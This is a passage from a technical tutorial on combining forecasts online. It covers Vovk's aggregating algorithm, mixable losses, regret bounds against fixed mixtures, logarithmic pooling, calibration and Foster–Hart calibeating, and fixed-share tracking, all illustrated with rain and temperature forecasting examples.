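m(y) = −(1/η) ln(p₁ exp(−ηℓ(f₁, y)) + … + p_N exp(−ηℓ(f_N, y))),

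where the pᵢ are the current weights. It is never more than the weighted average of the losses. A loss is *η-mixable* if, for any forecasts and any weights, a single forecast exists whose loss is at most m(y) for every possible y. Volodya Vovk's *aggregating algorithm* uses that forecast:

1. Set each weight in proportion to exp(−η × total past loss).
2. Compute m(y) for every possible outcome.
3. Announce a forecast whose loss is at most m(y) whichever outcome occurs.
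4. Add the new losses to the totals.

The regret bound takes three lines. If W(t) is the sum of the unscaled weights after round t, the mix loss of round t is −(1/η) ln(W(t)/W(t − 1)). Adding up all rounds, the terms in between cancel, and the selector's total loss is at most −(1/η) ln(W(T)/N). Since W(T) is at least exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is the best forecaster's total loss,

L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η.

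For squared loss and outcomes of 0 or 1, the forecast in step 3 has a simple formula. The selector makes the margin below m(y) the same for both outcomes, so that p² − m(0) = (1 − p)² − m(1). This gives

p = ½ + (m(0) − m(1))/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. The same forecast also works if the outcome can be any number between 0 and 1.

A larger η gives a better bound, so the selector wants the largest rate at which the loss is still mixable. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, compute it from the slopes and curvatures of the loss. Let ℓ₀(z) and ℓ₁(z) be the loss of forecast z when the outcome is 0 or 1, and let

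R(z) = (ℓ₀′ℓ₁′² − ℓ₁′ℓ₀′²) / (ℓ₀′ℓ₁″ − ℓ₁′ℓ₀″).

The largest rate is 1 divided by the maximum of R. For squared loss, R(z) = 2z(1 − z), which has a maximum of ½ at z = ½, so the largest rate is 2. For logarithmic loss, R is 1 everywhere, so the largest rate is 1. Absolute loss has no curvature, so the denominator of R is zero and no rate works.

| Loss | Largest η | Bound on total regret, ten forecasters |
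|---|---|---|
| Squared, on [0, 1] | 2 | 1.15 at any length |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2.30 at any length |
| Absolute | none | 33.9 over 1,000 rounds |

The general bound for exponential weights, 33.9, grows with the number of rounds, while the 1.15 does not. Haussler and colleagues also prove that the constants for mixable losses are the best possible when both the pool and the series are large.

The plain weighted average can't achieve the whole gain. Its guarantee for squared loss needs η ≤ ½, which makes the bound four times as large, or 4.61 for ten forecasters. Haussler and colleagues show why with two cases in which the weighted average is 0.5. In the first, the forecasts are 0 and 0.7 with weights 2/7 and 5/7, and the mixability condition requires a forecast above 0.52. In the second, the forecasts are 0.3 and 1 with weights 5/7 and 2/7, and the condition requires a forecast below 0.48.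 A rule that uses only the weighted average therefore can't satisfy the condition in both cases.

### The six days again

With η = 2, the aggregating algorithm does the following on the rain example. Each day's weights are the ones in force that morning.

| Day | Outcome | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
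| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.418 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.654 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.608 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.377 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.818 | 0.033 |

After day 6 the weights are 0.66 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.25 for C. The total loss is 0.872, so the regret against A is 0.322. This is within the bound of (ln 3)/2 = 0.55, which is tighter than the general bound of 1.82.

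Still, the simple average lost only 0.834, and a plain weighted average with the same weights would have lost 0.839. The aggregating forecast is slightly closer to 0.5 than the weighted average every day from day 2 on. Staying closer to 0.5 protects the selector on bad sequences but slightly raises its loss on this one, because most of the weight was on the right side on each of those days.

### Logarithmic loss and Bayes' rule

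Under logarithmic loss with η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability the forecaster gave the outcome. The update multiplies each weight by that probability and rescales, which is Bayes' rule with the initial weights as prior probabilities. The mix loss is the logarithmic loss of the weighted average, so the average is itself the aggregating forecast. On day 1 of the example, the three forecasters gave rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and their weights became 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. After six days the weights were 0.65, 0.08 and 0.27. The weighted average's total logarithmic loss was 2.73 and A's was 2.06, so the regret was 0.67, below the bound of ln 3 = 1.10.

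The bound holds on every sequence, even if all the forecasters are wrong, so it doesn't depend on the usual Bayesian interpretation of each weight as the probability that a forecaster is the true model.

*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) averages the forecasts of Bayesian models that have different priors or learning rates. Each model has a probability distribution over parameter values, and the selector can score it in two ways. Averaging the loss over the parameter values gives regret of order √(T ln N), while scoring the model's overall predictive distribution gives regret of order ln N, because the selector then works with the mix loss.

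All these results assume that the selector knows which loss matters. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) gives one randomised forecaster that has low regret under every mixable proper loss at once. Its expected regret grows like T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. This is much slower than the general √T rate, since going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies T^(1/3) by 10 and √T by about 32. A selector who commits to one loss can do better still and keep the regret constant.

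### Competing with the best fixed mixture

Matching the best single forecaster can be too modest a goal, as the airline data showed. A rule that aims at the best forecaster can even move away from a good blend. Suppose two forecasters predict a quantity between 0 and 1, the first always 0.10 too high and the second always 0.12 too low. Constant weights of 6/11 and 5/11 would make no error. Exponential weights with η = ½ start close to this blend, with equal weights and an error of 0.01. But the first forecaster's squared loss is lower by 0.0044 in every round, so weight slowly shifts to it. Over 10,000 rounds the weighted average has a total squared loss of about 90, compared with 100 for the first forecaster alone. The regret is about −10, which counts as a success, although the best fixed mixture has no loss.

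The *gradient trick* changes what the weights react to. Let ŷ be the selector's blend and g the slope of the loss at ŷ, which for squared loss is 2(ŷ − y). A convex graph lies on or above its tangent, so for any fixed weights q with blended forecast f_q,

ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(f_q, y) ≤ g × (ŷ − f_q).

The selector now gives each forecaster the substitute loss g × fᵢ and runs exponential weights on the total substitute losses. The substitute loss of any blend is the weighted average of the forecasters' substitute losses, so no fixed blend can have a lower total than the best single forecaster. A regret bound against the best single forecaster on the substitute losses therefore also holds against every fixed blend, and by the inequality it limits the true regret too.

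The substitute loss favors forecasters who would have moved the blend toward the outcome. Suppose the blend is 20 degrees and the day reaches 18, so g is 4. A forecast of 18.5 has a substitute loss of 74, and a poor forecast of 12 has a substitute loss of 48. The poor forecaster gains weight relative to the good one because more weight on 12 would have pulled the blend down faster. In the example with the two biased forecasters, the gradient trick with η = 0.0118 loses about 0.18 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 90 for ordinary exponential weights.

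Pfitzner and colleagues give the regret bound as M√(2T ln N) when the substitute losses lie between −M and M. For squared loss on [0, 1], M is effectively 1, because subtracting the same amount from every forecaster's substitute loss doesn't change the weights. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 67.9, twice the bound on regret against the best single forecaster.

The gradient trick uses only the tangent and ignores the curvature that makes squared loss mixable. An algorithm can use this curvature by treating every mixture of the N forecasters as a forecaster and averaging over all of them, each with a weight of exp(−η × its total loss). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the regret of this method by (N/η) ln(eηT/N). The bound is logarithmic in T even though there are infinitely many mixtures, because those close to the best one have nearly the same total loss and together start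 with enough weight.

Averaging over all mixtures means computing an integral in every round. For squared loss, Vovk, in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression*, avoids this by applying the aggregating algorithm to all linear combinations of the forecasts, including those with negative weights. After rescaling forecasts and outcomes to lie between −1 and 1, the selector keeps a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. In each round, with x the vector of new forecasts, the selector

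1. adds xxᵀ to A,
2. forecasts bᵀA⁻¹x, and
3. adds x times the outcome to b.

Ridge regression is the same except that it forecasts before step 1. Vovk constructs a sequence on which ridge regression loses four times as much as the best linear combination, because the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1 and ridge regression keeps forecasting the previous one. Vovk's method forecasts close to 0 on this sequence and loses about as much as the best combination. Its regret is at most N ln(T + 1) + 1 against any combination whose squared weights add up to at most 1, which includes every weighted average.

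Vovk also works out what Foster's 1991 theorem implies for the same problem with binary outcomes. The next table compares the four bounds for ten forecasters, with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1.

| Method | Bound against the best fixed mixture, 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient trick | 67.9 | 2,146 |
| Foster, two possible outcomes | 94.1 | 163 |
| Average over all mixtures, η = ½ | 98.2 | 236 |
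| Vovk's regression | 17.5 | 34.8 |

For squared loss, Vovk's regression has by far the best guarantee. The gradient trick works for any convex loss and needs only one running total per forecaster. Its bound also grows very slowly with the number of forecasters N, while the other three bounds grow at least roughly in proportion to N, so it is the natural choice for a pool of hundreds.

### Whole distributions

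A weather office often wants the full distribution of tomorrow's temperature. The continuous ranked probability score adds up squared losses over all thresholds x, so the results for squared loss apply at each threshold. If the temperature always lies between a and b degrees, the score is mixable with η = 2/(b − a). At each threshold, the combined distribution comes from the rain forecast formula with η = 2. F(x), the forecast probability that the temperature is at most x, replaces the probability of rain.

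Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, extend this to the best fixed mixture. Their algorithm, VT-MOS, works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of random weight vectors, uniformly from all those that are non-negative and add up to one. Each vector defines a mixture of the N forecast distributions.
2. Keep the total past score S of every mixture.
3. At each threshold, apply the aggregating formula to the values of F(x) from all the mixtures, with weights proportional to exp(−2S/(b − a)).
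4. When the outcome is known, add each mixture's new score to its total.

(The printed algorithm has exp(−2S) in step 3, which agrees with the theorem only if the range has been rescaled to length 1.)

If the selector could average over all mixtures exactly, instead of over a random sample, the regret against the best fixed mixture would be at most

(b − a)(N − 1)/2 × ln T + C,

where C does not depend on T. The proof compares the best mixture with its neighbours. Mixtures within a distance of order 1/T lose at most b − a more in total over the whole series. They make up a share of order T^(−(N − 1)) of all mixtures, and taking the logarithm of this share and dividing by η gives the leading term.

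The bound's growth rate is more impressive than its size. With five forecasters, a range of 40 degrees and two years of daily forecasts, the leading term is 527 degrees, or 0.72 a day. The algorithm's average score in the paper's test was about half a degree, so over two years the theorem alone doesn't rule out a regret as large as the whole loss. The proof uses worst-case values throughout, and Dhanuka and colleagues note that assumptions about the forecasters would tighten these values.

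One part of the proof is useful on its own. Let Lᵢ be forecaster i's total score, and let Dᵢⱼ be the total over all rounds of ∫(Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))² dx, a measure of how much forecasters i and j disagree. The total score of the mixture with weights q is

sum of qᵢLᵢ − sum over pairs of qᵢqⱼDᵢⱼ.

For five forecasters, 15 numbers therefore determine the score of every mixture. Squared loss has the same structure. In the rain example, the squared differences between A's and C's forecasts add up to 0.67, so the mixture of 87% A and 13% C loses 0.87 × 0.55 + 0.13 × 1.04 − 0.87 × 0.13 × 0.67 = 0.538. The formula also shows that a weak forecaster deserves weight when its disagreement with the others exceeds its extra loss.

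Dhanuka and colleagues train a neural network on past forecasts from the same models and add it to the pool as one more forecaster. The guarantee then covers the network as well, but the bound increases by (b − a)/2 × ln T.

### Forecasts outside the range of the pool

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast. Pfitzner and colleagues consider this an advantage because human forecasters find such a blend easy to interpret. It also means that if every model is two degrees too warm, every blend will be two degrees too warm. The aggregating forecast for squared loss also stays between the lowest and the highest forecast.

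Averaging probabilities can waste information. Neyman and Roughgarden's *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives an example with three possible outcomes. One forecaster has strong evidence against the first outcome and reports 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other has strong evidence against the second and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together they have nearly ruled out the first two outcomes, but the equal-weight average gives the third only 49.98%. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the forecasters' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. For two outcomes, this is the same as averaging the log odds. With equal weights, it gives the third outcome in the example 94.6%.

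In logarithmic pooling, one very small probability can ruin the pool. A weighted average is safe under logarithmic loss. If a forecaster gives zero probability to what happens, its weight drops to zero for good, but the selector's loss stays finite as long as another forecaster with positive weight gave the outcome positive probability. The ln N bound holds even though the loss has no upper limit. With logarithmic pooling, suppose the selector gives the first of two forecasters at least half the weight. The first forecaster gives an outcome probability exp(−T), the second gives it ½, and the outcome occurs. The pool loses at least about T/2 in that round. If the second forecaster is perfect from then on, its total loss is ln 2, and the selector can never make up the difference. If the second forecaster has more of the weight instead, the same argument works with the forecasters swapped, so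 no logarithmic pooling rule that sets its weights before seeing the forecasts can have low regret on every sequence.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every forecaster is calibrated. An adversary may choose the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, but an event that a forecaster gives a 10% chance must have a 10% chance given that forecast. An outcome to which someone assigned exp(−T) is then too rare to matter. Under this assumption, their algorithm's expected regret against the best fixed weights for logarithmic pooling is of order √T log T. The result still holds if forecasters understate probabilities by up to a constant factor.

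This guarantee is weaker than the others in this section because it holds on average over random outcomes, not for every individual sequence. A selector can check calibration only roughly, and can barely check it for the very small probabilities that cause the large losses. Logarithmic pooling makes sense when the forecasters have different evidence and a long record of extreme forecasts that were well calibrated. Otherwise the weighted average is safer, even though it sometimes makes the combined forecast less confident than the evidence allows.

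## Correcting forecasters as well as choosing among them

The weighting rules described so far react mainly to a forecaster's losses, but a forecaster can build up a large loss for two different reasons. It may be unable to tell wet days from dry ones, or it may tell them apart well but state the wrong probabilities, such as 70% on days when it rains 40% of the time. In the second case, correcting the probabilities keeps useful knowledge that lowering the forecaster's weight would throw away.

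### Calibration and refinement

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, at least for the numbers the forecaster uses often. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists check this. They ask someone for a series of probabilities, such as the chance of winning the current hand of bridge, and sort the answers into ten ranges. For each range, they plot how often the events happened against the middle of the range. The closer the plot is to a 45-degree line, the better the calibration.

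Professional forecasters can be far from that line. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) cites Philip Tetlock's study of pundits from 1985 to 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened about 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened about 12% of the time.

The days that share a forecast p form a *bin*. Let n(p) be the number of days in the bin and f(p) the fraction of them that were wet. The average squared loss over T days, or Brier score, is K + R, where

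K = sum over p of (n(p)/T) × (f(p) − p)²,

R = sum over p of (n(p)/T) × f(p)(1 − f(p)).

K is the *calibration score*, which measures how wrong the stated numbers are. R is the *refinement score*, the average variance of the outcomes within a bin, which is low when each bin contains days with similar outcomes. The split works because the average squared distance of a bin's outcomes from p equals their variance plus the squared distance of their mean from p.

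Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 50 days, of which 20 are wet, and 20% on another 50 days, of which 5 are wet. The Brier score is 0.215, the sum of the calibration score K = 0.05 and the refinement score R = 0.165. Someone who said 25% every day would score 0.1875, so a selector comparing raw scores would prefer that person, who doesn't distinguish between days at all. The first forecaster would have scored 0.165 and been chosen if they had said 40% and 10% instead of 70% and 20%.

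Calibration alone is a poor guide to a forecaster's quality. Foster and Hart (2023) show this in *Calibeating* with two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. The third row of the table adds their example of a forecaster who separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
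| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Changing the numbers attached to the bins changes K but not R. A forecaster who said 0% on every wet day and 100% on every dry day would have the worst possible Brier score, 1, but a refinement score of 0. Foster and Hart therefore take a low refinement score as the sign of expertise.

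### Calibration on any sequence

No deterministic rule stays calibrated on every sequence. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecast in every bin differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that randomising solves this problem, as it does in their 1993 rule for picking a forecaster. They showed that there is a randomised rule whose calibration score, with probability close to 1, ends up as close to zero as one likes on any sequence. As with any random pick, the day's forecast must stay hidden until the weather is settled.

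A short proof, which goes back to Sergiu Hart, treats forecasting as a game against Nature. The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. If Nature chose the sequence by a random procedure that the forecaster knew, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each morning and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, the expected calibration score would be at most 1/k. Since the forecaster can achieve this bound against every random procedure, the minimax theorem for finite games implies that a single randomised strategy achieves it against every sequence.

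This proof doesn't produce the strategy, but simple ones exist. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. So far it has rained on 36% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 38% of the days with a forecast of 40%, so the 30% forecast has been 6 points too low and the 40% forecast 2 points too high. The rule announces 30% with probability ¼ and 40% with probability ¾, in inverse proportion to the two errors. Whether or not it rains, the expected harm to one forecast's record and the expected benefit to the other's nearly cancel. There is always a neighbouring pair in which the lower value has been too low and the higher one too high, unless some value has no error, in which case the rule announces that value.

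By Foster and Hart's bound, the expected calibration score on this grid is at most

0.0025 + 11(ln T + 1)/T,

which is 0.014 after 10,000 days. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 12 percentage points between forecast and frequency. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that a calibration error shrinking like 1/√T is the best that any rule can guarantee in general.

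A weather office has to publish its forecasts, so a rule that requires hiding them is awkward for it. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, construct a deterministic rule that is calibrated in a weaker sense, which smooths the boundaries between bins. The office can publish its forecast, say 0.8606, and each user privately rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts are then calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to a small error.

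### Calibration as a test of knowledge

The grid rule above uses no meteorology, so a good calibration score can't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that shows the same weakness in other tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, then some randomised rule with no knowledge also has at least a 95% chance of passing it on every sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem.

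This result has limits. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently. Tests that compare forecasters are also harder to cheat than tests of one forecaster alone. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others gave particular forecasts, and no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it.

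Foster and Hart therefore recommend that a selector compare forecasters by their Brier scores. The calibration part of that score is the part the selector can remove without the forecaster's help.

### Calibeating one forecaster

In hindsight the repair is easy, since replacing each forecast by the frequency in its bin leaves R alone and reduces K to zero. Foster and Hart show how to achieve nearly the same thing day by day, and they call it *calibeating*, or beating a forecaster by the amount of the calibration score. The selector works as follows:

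1. For each number the forecaster uses, keep a count of the days and a count of the wet days.
2. When the forecaster announces a number, look up the earlier days with the same number and announce the fraction of them that were wet. The first time a number appears, announce anything.
3. When the outcome is known, add it to that bin.

If the forecaster uses m different numbers, then on every sequence of forecasts and outcomes

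selector's Brier score ≤ forecaster's Brier score − K + m(ln T + 1)/T.

No randomising is necessary. The last term is the extra loss from using past averages in place of the final ones. It shrinks as the record grows, as it does for the smooth losses that Merhav and Feder studied. It is at most 1/i on the i-th day in a bin, so it adds up to at most ln n + 1 over n days.

The past average can swing too far at first. In a longer version of the paper, Foster and Hart (2022) modify step 2 by starting each bin as if it already held one day that was half wet. The selector then announces (wet days + ½)/(days + 1). This change divides the last term of the bound by four. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller leading term for a single bin.

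The next table shows ten days on which a forecaster said 70% and it rained on four.

| Day in the bin | Outcome | Loss of 70% | Past average | Loss | With the half-wet start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 0.49 | 0.70 (forecaster's own) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | wet | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | dry | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | dry | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
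| 5 | wet | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 6 | dry | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 7 | wet | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 8 | dry | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 9 | dry | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | wet | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| **Total** | | **3.30** | | **3.79** | | **3.05** |

Forecasting 40% every day would have lost 2.40. After ten days the plain past average has still lost more than the uncorrected forecaster, mostly because it forecast 0% on day 2. If the same ten days repeat until the bin holds 100 days, the total losses are 33 for the forecaster, about 26 for the past average and about 25 for the version with the half-wet start.

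The rule doesn't use the bins' labels, so a forecaster can say "a nice day" instead of a number. A selector can also use the states of a memory rule as bins.

The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. They change a little almost every day, so each may end up alone in its bin. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that, in general, neither calibeating nor calibration implies the other. Foster and Hart obtain both with a randomised rule that sorts the days by the forecaster's number and the selector's number, but if each can take eleven values, the rule needs 121 bins.

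### Calibeating several forecasters

With several forecasters, the selector makes one bin for each combination of forecasts. If A says 70% and B says 20% today, the selector announces the past frequency of rain on days when A said 70% and B said 20%. Splitting a bin never raises the refinement score, so the selector's Brier score ends up close to or below every forecaster's refinement score.

This goal is stronger than matching the best forecaster or the best fixed mixture. Foster and Hart note in an addendum that the combined bins compete with every function of the forecasts, including all their weighted averages.

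Suppose two forecasters each say 30% or 70%, the four combinations are equally common, and it rains exactly when the two disagree. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.29. The best fixed mixture scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day. Now suppose a selector keeps a bin for each of the four combinations and forecasts the frequency of rain in that bin, starting each bin with one imaginary day that counts as half wet. Its total loss never exceeds 1.65, however long the series.

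The drawback is that each new forecaster multiplies the number of bins. The table gives the bound on the extra loss per day when every forecaster uses eleven values and each bin has the half-wet start.

| Forecasters | Bins | Extra loss, 10,000 days | Extra loss, 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.003 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.031 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 161,051 | no useful bound | 0.60 |

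Always saying 50% costs only 0.25 a day, so with three forecasters the guarantee is worthless even after 27 years of daily forecasts.

Correcting each forecaster separately and then combining the corrected forecasts, which Foster and Hart also suggest, takes fewer bins. Ten forecasters need 110. If the selector combines them with the aggregating algorithm for squared loss, the total excess over any one forecaster's refinement score is at most 28.1 for the bins plus 1.15 for the choice among ten, or about 0.003 a day over 10,000 days. However, this method can't find patterns that depend on combinations of forecasts. If it rains when two forecasters disagree and stays dry when they agree, each corrected forecast is close to 50%, and so is any blend of them.

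### Other losses and decisions

These results use squared loss. Foster and Hart (2025) ask in *Proper Calibeating* which of them hold for other proper losses. Every proper loss splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. If a rule is calibrated in the usual sense, the calibration part of every bounded proper loss tends to zero.

Calibeating depends on the loss. In one ten-day example, the first forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five, while the second says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the lower squared loss, 0.15 against 0.16, but a slightly higher spherical loss, another bounded proper loss, at 0.1757 against 0.1754. A selector who corrects forecasts for one loss may therefore make them slightly worse under another.

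The past-average rule still calibeats under every proper loss that changes smoothly enough with the forecast. It can fail when a small change in the forecast can reverse a decision. Suppose a user prepares for rain whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and the days go dry, wet, dry, wet. The past average is 50% before every dry day and below 50% before every wet one, so the user is wrong every day. Following the leader fails in the same way. The randomised rule with two-way bins avoids this and calibeats under every bounded proper loss.

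The 2025 paper also connects calibration to what users gain from forecasts. Suppose a user follows a fixed table that gives an action for each forecast. The user's regret is how much better the best table in hindsight would have done, and it equals the calibration score under the proper loss defined by the user's loss function. Forecasts are therefore calibrated for every bounded proper loss exactly when no user with a bounded loss function could have done better in the long run by using a different table.

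### When to correct, and how much data a bin needs

A selector should normally correct forecasts before weighting them, because raw scores can rank forecasters wrongly, as the 70% and 20% example showed. The US National Blend of Models corrects its input models for bias before weighting them. Keeping the raw forecasts in the pool beside the corrected ones guards against bad corrections, and doubling the pool this way raises the aggregating algorithm's bound on total squared loss by only (ln 2)/2, or 0.35.

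Whether a correction pays depends on how wrong the number is and how often the forecaster uses it. If a bin's forecast is off by g, correcting it saves g² a day. With the half-wet start, the cost of learning the right number over n days is at most (ln n + 1)/4. The saving is certain to exceed the cost after the following number of days in that bin:

| Error in the stated probability | Days needed in the bin |
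|---|---|
| 30 points | 9 |
| 20 points | 27 |
| 10 points | 151 |
| 5 points | 764 |

These are worst-case figures, but they suggest correcting only large errors when the record is short. Chance can also produce an apparent error. In a bin of 25 independent days with a true frequency of 40%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

With fewer bins, each one fills faster. Rounding forecasts to the nearest ten per cent gives eleven bins, and the loss from learning is then at most 0.003 a day over 10,000 days, compared with 0.026 for 101 bins of one per cent. The rounding itself adds about 0.0008 a day if the true chances are spread evenly over each ten-point range. Very fine bins can make the method fail. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster who uses each number only twice, first on a dry day and then on a wet one. The selector then loses at least 0.5 a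 day on average, while the refinement score is only 0.25.

For temperatures, a single correction is often enough to start with. The selector subtracts the average past error from today's forecast, as if all the errors were in one bin. If a model's errors lie between −3 and 7 degrees, then by the same argument about running averages, the total squared error over T days exceeds that of the best constant correction by at most 100(ln T + 1), or about 0.8 squared degrees a day over 1,000 days. A steady bias of 2 degrees adds 4 squared degrees a day to the error, so the correction is worth making. The guarantees for both kinds of correction compare them only with the best fixed correction. Both also give an error from ten years ago the same weight as yesterday's, so they adapt slowly when a forecaster's pattern of errors changes.

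## When the best forecaster changes, is missing or is scored late

For about ten days in December 2021, nearly every model in the French temperature trial made two-day-ahead forecasts that were far too warm for Chamonix, in the Alps. Only two forecasters stayed accurate, and every no-regret rule in the trial kept both their weights near zero throughout.

The two were the 10% and 30% quantiles of an ensemble model, meaning the temperatures that the model gives the actual temperature a 10% and a 30% chance of falling below. Such forecasts are too cold on most days by design. Pfitzner and colleagues had included them so that the outcome would nearly always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, because a weighted average can't leave that range. By that December the two had accumulated large losses over about 620 days, which ten good days could not offset. The rules' guarantees still held,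 because they are relative to the best single forecaster or the best fixed mixture over the whole period, and neither of these relied on the cold quantiles.

(One sentence in that paper dates the event to December 2022, but the caption of its figure has the winter of 2021–2022. The sequel, by Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, names December 2021 and places it around round 630, which was 19 December 2021.)

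### Forgetting old losses

With a *sliding window* of w rounds, the selector uses each forecaster's total loss over only the last w rounds, and the rest of the rule stays the same. Météo-France's operational system uses a 60-day window.

In the French trial, forgetting made the forecasts worse on average. The error of the no-regret rules fell as the window grew, with a large drop at about 360 days, when the window first covers the season of the day being forecast. The error rose slightly near 300 and 600 days, where the extra data come from other seasons. Even a 60-day window beat the simple average. A 500-day window let the weights change far more, but was too long for them to react to the ten days in Chamonix.

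*Discounting* gradually reduces the weight of old losses. Each day the selector multiplies every total by a factor γ a little below 1, then adds the new loss. The US National Blend of Models uses a scheme of this kind that reduces old losses by 2.5% a day from September to May and by 5% a day in summer, so a loss counts half as much after about 27 days, or 14 in summer. Pfitzner and colleagues found that this method, unlike the no-regret rules, soon stopped improving as the window grew.

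Fast discounting also limits what any rule can guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a rule can make the age-weighted average of past regrets tend to zero on every sequence only if the age weights add up to infinity. If the weights fall by 5% a day, they add up to 20, so the latest day always has at least a twentieth of the total weight. If the pool is "always rain" and "always dry" and the loss is absolute, some sequence leaves any selector with a discounted average regret of at least 0.025, however long the series. If a loss t days old has weight 1/(t + 1)^a instead, the average regret shrinks as fast as without discounting when a is below ½. It shrinks more slowly when a is between ½ and 1, and no rule can guarantee that it tends to zero when a is above 1.

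### Fixed share

The *fixed share* rule from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) uses the whole record and adds one step to exponential weights. After the usual update, once the weights are normalized, the selector takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the amount collected equally among all N forecasters, so no weight falls below α/N. With α = 0, the rule is ordinary exponential weights.

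The guarantee compares the selector with the best *sequence* of forecasters that changes at most m times, such as A for 300 days, then C for 500, then A again. The proof treats every possible sequence as a forecaster and runs exponential weights over all of them. For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, about 5 × 10¹⁸ sequences change exactly five times. But suppose the starting weight of each sequence is the chance of producing it by drawing a forecaster at random and then, before each later round, drawing again with probability α. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the N weights of fixed share then give exactly the same selection probabilities as the full list. A sequence with m changes has a starting weight of at least (1/N)(α/N)^m(1 − α)^(T−1−m), so the regret against it is at most

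(1/η) × [(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8.

The best α is m/(T − 1), the share of rounds with a change. The table gives the bounds for ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds with the best α and η. The last column applies the same sharing step to the aggregating algorithm for squared loss, where the term ηT/8 disappears and η is 2.

| Changes | Bound for general losses | Bound for squared loss |
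|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 79.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 150 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 271 | 73.2 |

For general losses, just twenty changes of the best forecaster allow a regret of 0.27 a round, which is too much to be useful. For mixable losses, the rule can tolerate many more changes.

Herbster and Warmuth also give a version called variable share, in which a forecaster with loss ℓ gives up a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight, so one that makes no error gives up nothing. For losses between 0 and 1, the extra loss then depends on the total loss of the best sequence rather than on the length of the series.

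The number of changes is unknown in advance, so the selector has to guess α or learn it. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a method that learns α automatically and stores a number for each forecaster and each round. Under logarithmic loss, the additional loss is the same as for estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, roughly ½ ln T over T rounds, or 3.5 for 1,000 rounds.

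### How long recovery takes

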